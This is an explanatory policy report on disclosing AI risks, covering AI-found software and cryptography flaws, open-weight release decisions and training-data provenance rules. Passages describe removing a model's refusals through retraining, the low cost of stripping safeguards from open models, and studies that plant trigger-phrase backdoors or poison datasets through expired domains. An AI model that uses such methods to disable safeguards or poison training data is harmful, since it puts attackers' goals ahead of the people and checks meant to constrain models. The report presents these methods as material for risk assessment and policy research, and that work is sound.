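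Two company reports from 2025 illustrate what the STREAM standard is for. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a changed version of ProtocolQA, a published set of laboratory questions, and replaced multiple choice with open answers to make the test harder. The change was sensible, but outsiders can compare the score with earlier ones only if OpenAI documents exactly what it altered, which would not help an attacker. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described the company's own controlled trial of how far AI helps people acquire and plan to use biological weapons. The trial provides better evidence than a quiz, but its tasks are sensitive, so a statement from an outside body would be more suitable than full publication. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to three company reports from that spring. All three predate the standard, so their gaps reflect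 the companies' reporting habits rather than a refusal to follow it.

### Private notice, repair, publication

A test result describes what a model might do for an attacker. When a model finds a real flaw in somebody's software, the developer holds information that the software's maintainers need immediately and attackers would like just as much. Coordinated disclosure normally runs like this:

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and reports it privately to the maintainers.
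2. The maintainers write a repair, and the two sides agree on a publication date. Ninety days is a common limit.
3. The maintainers release the repair with a public advisory, which usually gives the flaw a number in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities.
4. The finder publishes the technical details, often after a further delay so that users can install the repair.

The deadline matters because a slow maintainer could otherwise leave users in the dark indefinitely. It also assumes that maintainers can keep up.

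### Project Glasswing's backlog

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, challenged that assumption within weeks. By May 22, 2026, the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the bottleneck has shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the project later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries.

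The best public figures are for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs, or 6%, according to the company's count quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The rate was higher for flaws of high or critical severity, with 75 of 530 repaired, or 14%, according to an account of Anthropic's report on longform.social. Maintainers were apparently fixing the worst flaws first. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports from other people.

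Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 confirmed repairs in Anthropic's ledger, 2,096 reported flaws with no confirmed repair and 245 withdrawn findings. Only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, which implies a total of about 26,000. More than 23,000 were still unreported, though many of those may prove to be false alarms when a person checks them. Confirmed repairs had risen by 105 in roughly four months. At that pace, maintainers would need more than six years to clear the reports they already had.

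No deadline works well with a backlog like this. If a finder publishes everything after ninety days, attackers learn about hundreds of unfixed flaws. If it waits, users keep running the vulnerable code while other companies' models become good enough to find the same flaws. It seems more useful to send fewer reports, starting with the most serious flaws, and to include a proposed fix with each.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that outsiders can't check any of this. He finds it odd that so few flaws had been repaired, criticises Anthropic for withholding the details and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He is right that a total of ten thousand is weak evidence when nobody can inspect the items. The repaired flaws are easier to examine, since 88 of the 97 in May had a public record, and Mosk's study of the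 firms with access also uses public data. For flaws without a public record, Anthropic could publish a hash of each private report and later prove when it had written it. Withdrawals make up roughly a tenth of the findings that had left the queue, and a rising share would suggest that Anthropic was wasting maintainers' time.

### The lattice results that Anthropic published

A flaw in a cipher takes longer to fix than a flaw in a program, because every system that uses the cipher has to change. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. NIST has therefore issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should resist quantum computers. Two of these standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

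Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and agreed the release with them. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review, and it was withdrawn 17 hours after publication.

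The November results concerned standards that organisations were already adopting. On November 16, Anthropic sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). Anthropic also informed the US government. On November 30, it published the mathematics, and the panel released its assessment the same day.

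The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why this doesn't break the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. The algorithm's advantage appears as each structured component of the lattice gets larger, but these standards keep that size fixed and add more components to increase security. At the sizes in use, the new attack requires vastly more computation than older attacks that are already infeasible. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number far larger than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe, would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

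The panel still expects somebody to improve the attack soon. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level that each application can support, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. Anthropic also reported that it failed to find a better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or a better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The panel counts these failures as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices.

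Anthropic chose its first readers, and the panel used AI models to help estimate the computing resources the attack would need, so an outsider might reasonably want a second opinion, which publication made easy to get. One day later, Ryan (2026) analysed the work for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* and agreed that it doesn't break lattice-based cryptography. On December 3, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards, and urged organisations to speed up their transition.

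Publishing the algorithm gave future attackers a starting point, but nobody yet has a quantum computer that could use it. Publication also gave defenders time to diversify and let outside checkers examine both the algorithm and the assessment of it.

### The discoveries that stayed secret

On December 2, three US cybersecurity bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries that affected some cryptography already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA told operators of classified systems to accelerate their migration immediately. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) notes that eight technology companies supported the faster move, but the NSA didn't name the affected systems. According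 to a news report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), UK officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the government and were withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates.

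| | Lattice results | Discoveries about cryptography in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw them first | Several cryptographers and the US government | The US government; some companies also received briefings |
| What is public | The mathematics | That the weaknesses exist, are mathematical and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Who can check how serious they are | Anyone with the expertise | Only people with private access |
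| What defenders can do | Continue migrating, with stronger settings and mixed schemes | Migrate sooner, without knowing which weakness they are escaping |

The case for secrecy is much stronger here than for the lattice results. People depend on the affected cryptography now, and replacing it takes years. An executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems to new cryptography and until 2035 to finish. A ninety-day disclosure deadline would have given attackers the method long before most defenders could respond.

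Secrecy doesn't help people whose encrypted messages an adversary has already collected. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. Migrating to new encryption protects what people send afterwards, but it can't change the encryption on copies already taken.

Above all, outsiders couldn't tell how serious the discoveries were. Johnson (2026) observes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* that neither the companies nor the government have said whether the discoveries only weaken the mathematical assumptions or defeat the systems completely. People speculated online, and some feared that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. NIST's statement didn't settle the matter, because its expression of confidence appears to cover only the published lattice work, as the privacy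 researcher Christopher Soghoian points out.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) adds that the experts who know more are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. He also notes that a panicked migration can knock out important systems, and asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. No public evidence settles that, but the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has a stake in its own advice about what to keep secret. Soghoian wants outside cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak, with NIST representing the government.

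Naming the affected algorithms would have shown attackers with capable models where to search, but the government and the companies could have said more without naming them. The December 5 statement clarified that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards and have nothing to do with the lattice papers. Neither fact would help an attacker much, and including both in the first announcement would have prevented some of the confusion. An independent panel could also have read the findings and published a signed judgement of their severity, as CIRG did for the lattice results. Without such a judgement, outsiders have to infer the severity from the companies' behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they take the problem seriously even if it isn't immediate.

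The NSA may restrict future work of this kind. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report of December 6 that the agency might require security clearances and a first look at findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) attributes the plans to two people familiar with the matter. Soghoian calls the pause a shutdown imposed by the NSA. The day before the report, Anthropic and OpenAI argued that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

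Giving the government a first look at findings need not prevent publication, since it also saw the lattice results before they were published. Clearances could do more damage if they stopped researchers from discussing their findings with uncleared colleagues, because that would exclude many of the people best able to find a mistake. CIRG has asked AI labs to share what they tried, which systems withstood their attacks and how much effort they spent on each. Under the rules the NSA is considering, the labs might need the agency's permission to answer.

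## Deciding whether to publish model weights

Publishing a model's weights gives people the abilities that a test report only describes, because anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. The developer can release a safer version later but can't make anyone switch to it.

### What outsiders gain and the developer gives up

An "open weights" release discloses less than an "open source" one. Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can replicate the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that described its training data as fully as the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium did release its model's weights, data and code, but most people who download an open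 model can inspect its weights without learning what data it was trained on.

Published weights let researchers study a model's internal computations, switch off its safeguards and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version, which is impossible if a company changes its hosted model without notice. Running a model locally also protects privacy. For example, a hospital can summarise patient records on its own computers without the developer seeing them. Some uses would hardly exist without published weights. Mozilla describes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a model that diagnoses cassava disease offline on a farmer's phone.

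A developer that publishes a model's weights loses three means of control. It can't monitor use, which protects the hospital's patients but also hides criminals. It can't withdraw the model. It also can't keep the safeguards in place, because a downloader can leave out the filters that surround a hosted model and train away the refusals built into the weights. In a report on Chinese models, written jointly with another committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that stripping the safeguards from a leading open model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. It adds that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, which makes the copies much harder to trace than physical equipment.

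### Marginal risk

Since people can already get dangerous information elsewhere, a developer should ask how much risk releasing its model's weights would add. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, focused a 2024 report on this question. It defined marginal risk as the risk that widely available weights create beyond the risk from existing technologies, including closed models. This is the expected harm if the developer releases the weights minus the expected harm if it doesn't.

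The added risk from publishing a model's weights depends heavily on what the model is compared with. The model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine, some compared with a closed model that refuses dangerous requests, and none compared with an open model that is already available. NTIA considered two dangers to public safety, help with weapons of mass destruction and with cyberattacks, and admitted that nobody knew how much protection the safeguards on closed models gave.

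NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered three options: restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and promoting openness. It recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions at that time. Its definition is still the usual starting point, but the report is otherwise mainly of historical interest, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025 and the models it discussed were much weaker than today's.

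### Testing what a misuser could build

OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss in August 2025 are the best-documented attempt to apply the idea. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that a determined attacker would alter the model first. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a model like it from scratch. They then played that attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods:

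1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and checked that its other abilities had survived.
2. They trained one version to do as well as possible on biology, with specialist material and a web browser.
3. They trained another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.
4. They compared the results with other open models, with human experts where possible, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

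OpenAI's threshold for concern was a level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this level by giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below it.

The altered biology model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1, an open model, with browsing. It fell short of experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss outperformed o3. Every model scored zero on attacks against simulated networks unless it received hints.

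The version that OpenAI planned to publish scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the approximate expert baseline.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models, and their findings contributed to the decision to publish.

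This was a serious test, though OpenAI was judging its own product. The team didn't retrain the rival open models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was by comparison. But the training sets were small and the tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than the team did. Attackers can also apply later techniques to the 2025 weights, which no test from 2025 could cover.

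Much of the public evidence on the strongest open models of 2026 comes from outsiders who tested them after release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes one such evaluation, in which the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received. This result is useful, but it came too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

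### Small steps add up

A developer that considers only marginal risk can approve every release in a long series and still contribute to a dangerous result. Suppose experts consider a score of 60 on a test of weapons capabilities alarming, and the best open model scores 48. Four companies then release models one after another, each scoring three points higher than the last. Each company can truthfully say that its model added little, but the fourth model reaches the score that experts consider alarming.

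Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A developer needs a fixed limit on that risk, whatever others have published, and should set it before seeing its model's score. But once a rival has published a more dangerous model, withholding a less dangerous one may protect nobody.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best recent estimates put open models a few months behind closed ones, though the gap varies with the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap is longer if developers reached these scores earlier with models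 they kept private, as they may have.

In cybersecurity the lag seems somewhat greater. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, bases its estimate on a comparison of closed models with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the type of test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions, so comparisons based on those could exaggerate what a new open model can do.

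The House chairmen argue that nobody should rely on a six-month lag any longer, especially in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. This contradicts Barry's estimate less than it seems to, because that estimate is based on an index of many abilities, theirs concerns a single important one, and the two figures differ by only a month or two.

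The size of the gap affects the marginal-risk argument in two ways, because a release can add to what closed models offer and to what other open models offer. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo illustrate the difference. When Kimi's weights appeared on November 4, only closed models scored higher, and their developers could still monitor users and ban them. Ergo followed on December 1 with a lower score than Kimi's, so in general ability it offered a misuser little that they couldn't already download. (A general score can hide an unusual talent for biology or hacking, so Ergo would still need its own tests.)

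As open models catch up with closed ones, releasing a new leading open model becomes more dangerous, because the world has had less time to see what such a model can do and to prepare for it. If the gap disappeared, an open model could be the first to have some harmful ability. Releasing a model less capable than the leading open one adds less risk when many similar open models are already available.

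A short gap also means that a closed developer's caution provides less protection. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly so that defenders could repair software first, but five months later maintainers had fixed only a small fraction of the reported flaws. Opponents of restrictions can argue that a few months' delay achieves little, while supporters can argue that defenders need every one of those months.

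### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Supporters of openness argue that if a handful of companies control the only capable models, those companies decide who may use them, at what price and for which purposes. Outside researchers can then study only what the companies allow. With open models, a small software project can use the same tools as a large bank without waiting for an invitation to a programme like Project Glasswing. Open models also cost less. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price. One country's restrictions wouldn't stop developers elsewhere from publishing, so they might mainly hurt its own researchers and companies.

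The case for restricting model weights is that publishing them can't be undone. A company that discovers a dangerous use of its hosted model can block it the same day. Once the weights are public, the company can't block that use, so everyone else has to adapt, and some harms happen before they can. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. The House report also cites public accounts of an attacker breaking into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 with an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from China's DeepSeek.

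These events have unsettled at least one prominent supporter of open models. Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a run of serious software flaws that people were calling "Black October". He saw this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He took some comfort from the strain on security teams, because it meant people were working hard on repairs, but he expected the number of flaws to keep rising for a long time.

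The argument for publishing weights is stronger for hacking than for biology, because defenders can patch vulnerable software but have no comparable way to protect people from a pathogen. It therefore seems reasonable to publish a model that adds some marginal cybersecurity risk but not one that would substantially help untrained people make biological weapons, even if both models score the same on tests of general capability.

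### The US position in late 2026

US policy has moved from NTIA's watchful approach towards promoting open models. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 let developers decide whether to release weights and told agencies to support open models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

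The House chairmen take the same position in their report of November 20. They found that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American systems. Their twelve recommendations include an American open-weight programme, records of which models a product contains, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using Chinese models in federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

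The report mixes two kinds of risk. Hidden behaviour, foreign influence and dependence on a foreign supplier are risks tied to a model's origin. Publishing the weights creates a different risk, because anyone can then strip the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars, and this would apply equally to an American replacement. An American programme would reduce only the first kind of risk, so it would need tests like those for gpt-oss before each release.

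### Personal data inside the weights

Publishing a model's weights can protect the privacy of the people who use it but expose the people in its training data. A model trained on web pages may be able to reproduce somebody's address or medical history. If it can, anyone who downloads the weights can try to extract that information.

European privacy law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers would like their models to count as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, has made that difficult. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The developer has to show that two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

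- that somebody could extract the person's data directly from the model;
- that somebody could obtain the data from the model's answers, deliberately or by accident.

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that only employees can reach may therefore pass with less testing than a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods. A filter on the model's answers may help with the second condition, but does nothing against a person who holds the weights. The EDPB also points out that surviving known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. A developer that hosts its model can respond to new attacks, while one that has published the weights has to rely on the protection it built in beforehand.

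If a model fails the test, the GDPR applies. Publication can still be legal, but the developer needs a legal basis for using the data and must respect people's rights. A company that deploys somebody else's model must also make appropriate checks that the developer didn't build it from unlawfully processed data, even if the company downloaded the model from a public site.

The conflict is hardest to resolve when someone wants their data deleted. The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. If a woman finds that a hosted model repeats her old address, the developer can quickly block the answer and try to remove the information through further training, a technique called unlearning. If the weights are public, the developer can do the same to its own copy and publish a corrected version, but copies that others have already downloaded will still contain her address.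 The GDPR requires a company that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing it about an erasure request. However, the developer may not know who they are, and the law doesn't cover people who run the model for purely personal purposes.

The useful protections therefore come before release. The EDPB suggests removing or replacing names in the training data, leaving time between collection and training for people to object, and applying differential privacy during training. It also suggests letting people report cases where a model repeats their data. A developer could host the model for several months, collect such reports and correct the model before publishing the weights. That would catch some problems, but not those affecting people who never thought to ask the model about themselves.

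### Where the EU's open-source exemptions stop

The EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from only some of its requirements. It has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished applications, and for the general-purpose models inside them.

The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. An open-source tool for screening job applicants is therefore not exempt, because the Act treats recruitment as high-risk.

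Developers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or supply information to companies that build on their models. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train their models.

The relief for models has two important limits:

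- **Systemic risk.** The exemptions end when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then document and test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, just as a closed developer must.
- **The licence.** Users must be free to run, change and share the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 exclude licences restricted to research, those that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users, and models that the developer charges for.

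The second limit may apply to some popular models. The House report notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. People can download such a model for free, but under the Commission's reading its developer would have to provide the full documentation.

Waiving documentation requirements for open models is only partly justified. Published weights let outsiders test a model, but they don't show how the developer tested it or what the developer left out of the training data. The EU AI Act lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For an open-weight model, such an order could shut down the official download page but leave copies that people have already downloaded in use.

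### Choosing a form of access

A developer has several choices between keeping a model closed and publishing everything:

| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, answers only | Test the model's behaviour | Monitor, correct and withdraw it | The developer changes the model or blocks awkward tests |
| Hosted research access | Retrain the model and study its internal workings on the developer's servers | Monitor, correct and withdraw it | Researchers depend on the developer's permission, and it can see their work |
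| Weights for vetted researchers | Almost anything, on their own machines | Enforce a contract | A single leak makes the release public |
| Staged release | More at each stage, often starting with a hosted or smaller version | Stop before the next stage | The stages become a timetable that nobody reconsiders |
| Full release | Anything | Publish a better version | Nobody can reverse it |

Two early cases show how the options between closed and fully open weights work. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months and looked for signs of misuse between stages. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and a copy was circulating publicly within about a week. A developer should therefore give weights to a large group of researchers only if it could accept a full release. As NTIA observed, a developer can also combine approaches by opening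 a base model while keeping the customised product closed.

For most safety questions, hosted research access can provide much of the scrutiny that open weights would, if the developer accepts tests it dislikes and keeps old versions available. But it doesn't let people run the model privately on their own hardware or independently of the developer. A company that gives scrutiny as its reason for a full release should explain which studies hosted access would prevent.

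In the toxin test, 18 of the 30 volunteers who used the model planned the step correctly. Repairing the filter makes the hosted version safer but doesn't protect a released one, since anyone who downloads the model can remove the filter. Suppose the developer then tests a third group of 30 with the best existing open model, and 17 succeed. With groups this small, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a success rate about 22 points lower with the developer's model to one 28 points higher, so failing to find a marginal risk does not show that the risk is small. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take roughly 750 volunteers in each group.

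A developer can't undo the release of model weights, so it should require better evidence for publishing them than for launching the hosted version. Waiting six months to release a model that turns out to be harmless sets researchers and users back six months, while the harm from releasing a dangerous one can continue indefinitely. But a developer could also keep using caution as an excuse not to release the weights, so if it waits, it should publish the test results in a safe form, state what evidence would change its decision and set a date to review it.

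## Disclosing where training data came from

Developers seldom say what they trained a model on, even when they publish its weights. Outsiders need a separate disclosure to learn the data's provenance (where it came from, how the developer obtained it and under what rights). The EU and California now require such a disclosure.

### Who asks, and how much they need

A novelist wants to know whether a developer copied her books. A man who described his illness on a forum wants to know whether his post is in the training data. A hospital buying a chatbot may only need to know whether the developer trains on customers' conversations.

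Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, arrange disclosures by how close they bring an outsider to the data. The most distant is a description of the sources, licences and filtering. Closer in is "membership access", which tells someone whether a particular document is in the dataset, and beyond that come a sample of the data and the whole dataset. They then match each aim to the least disclosure that would serve it. With a row added for tampering, the main results are:

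| Who asks | Question | Least detail that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Does the developer train on personal data? | A general description |
| Copyright holder | Is my work in the dataset? | An answer about that work |
| Person | Is my post in the dataset? | An answer about that post |
| Model tester | Did the model see my test questions in training? | An answer about each question |
| Bias researcher | Does the data represent the people the model will serve? | A large random sample |
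| Tampering researcher | Did the developer collect a page after somebody altered it? | The page's address, collection date and hash |

Developers can satisfy the buyer with one honest sentence, but they can't answer the novelist's question with a general description of the data. Even with the full dataset, the bias researcher couldn't tell whether the model is biased, because developers can give some examples more weight than others during training.

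### What a source list can give away

A list of sources may lead readers to illegal material. LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models, contained billions of captioned web links. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that more than a thousand of the linked pictures were confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Everyone who had downloaded the dataset therefore had links to them. LAION withdrew it and later released a cleaned version. But Thiel could find the images only because the list was public, and the same links might have remained in a private dataset. A developer can check its data against child-protection agencies' records of known images and publish how many it removed, without publishing any addresses.

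A list of training sources can also threaten privacy. If it names a small patients' forum, a reader would know to try extracting that forum's posts from the model.

The commercial worry is that rivals will copy a developer's data sources and the proportions in which it uses them. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the example of legal data, which many developers would take from court websites but only some from less obvious collections. A rival that learned about those collections could gather them too. This is a reasonable concern for obscure sources and exact proportions, but a rival would gain little from learning that a developer used Wikipedia.

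Attackers might use a published list of training sources to decide where to plant text or images. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could have bought expired domains that hosted images for two large datasets and replaced 0.01% of the images for $60. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase, and that larger models took no more documents to poison than smaller ones.

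An attacker can't change what a developer has already collected, but could alter web pages before the developer's crawlers (the programs that gather them) return. Disclosing the names of the biggest sites adds little to what an attacker could guess, but a list of exact addresses with a crawling schedule would help a great deal. A developer can keep the addresses and schedule private. It can also record a hash of each page when first collecting it, which would reveal later changes but not tampering before the first visit.

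### The EU's template

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) turns this into a form covering every stage of training. The detail required depends on the source:

- Overall size: for text, one of three ranges, with the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The developer also describes the languages and types of content and gives the latest collection date.
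- Public datasets: a name and link for each large one, meaning more than 3% of all the public data used in that medium, and a general description of the others.
- Licensed data: whether the developer has commercial licences from rightsholders, and for which media.
- Other private datasets: names only if they are publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
- Scraped websites: the crawlers' names and behaviour, the months of collection, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
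- User data: whether the developer trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products.
- Synthetic data: which AI models generated it.
- Processing: how the developer respected copyright holders' refusals and removed illegal content.

The form does not require developers to disclose the proportions of their training data mix. The Commission requires specifics only where somebody needs them to exercise a legal right, and otherwise protects commercial secrets. It requires little information about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. That reasoning does not cover, for example, a freelance journalist whose newspaper licensed its archive without telling her.

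Under the notice, the AI Office begins supervising on August 2, 2026, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The office may check that a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether the developer used a particular work.

### A crawl of 200,000 domains

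Suppose a developer's own crawler collects a trillion tokens of text from 200,000 domains. Assume the second-largest domain supplies half as much text as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on, a pattern that websites often roughly follow.

| | Larger developer | Small or medium-sized developer |
|---|---|---|
| Domains listed | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Domains left out | 180,000 | 199,000 |
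| Share of the text that comes from listed domains | 82% | 59% |
| Text a site needs to make the list | About 3.9 million tokens | About 78 million tokens |

For the smaller firm, 5% would be 10,000 domains, so the limit of 1,000 applies. A small firm that crawls many domains therefore reveals very little about who supplied its data.

A local-history site with 1,000 pages of about 600 words each, or roughly 800,000 tokens, would rank about 98,000th. The owner would need five times as much text to appear on the larger developer's list and nearly a hundred times as much to appear on the smaller one's. When she doesn't find her site, she can't tell whether the developer didn't use it or it was too small to list. She could search her server's records for the crawler's name, but a visit doesn't prove that the developer kept her pages after filtering.

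The template requires only the main domain, such as example.com, so a writer whose blog is hosted on a large platform would see the platform listed but not know whether her blog was used.

The list may also be missing. The template treats ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, as public datasets. If the developer took all 200,000 domains from there, it would name and link to the archive instead of listing domains. This may help the local historian more than a list would, because she can look up her site in Common Crawl's public index. But she would still have only the developer's general account of which parts of the archive it used.

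### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since January 1, 2022, if Californians can use them, even for free. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The court ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) sets out what it must include:

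1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
3. the number of data points, in ranges or estimates if necessary;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
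9. any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose;
10. when the data were collected, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and national security or defence systems available only to a federal body. It has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models, as Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) points out.

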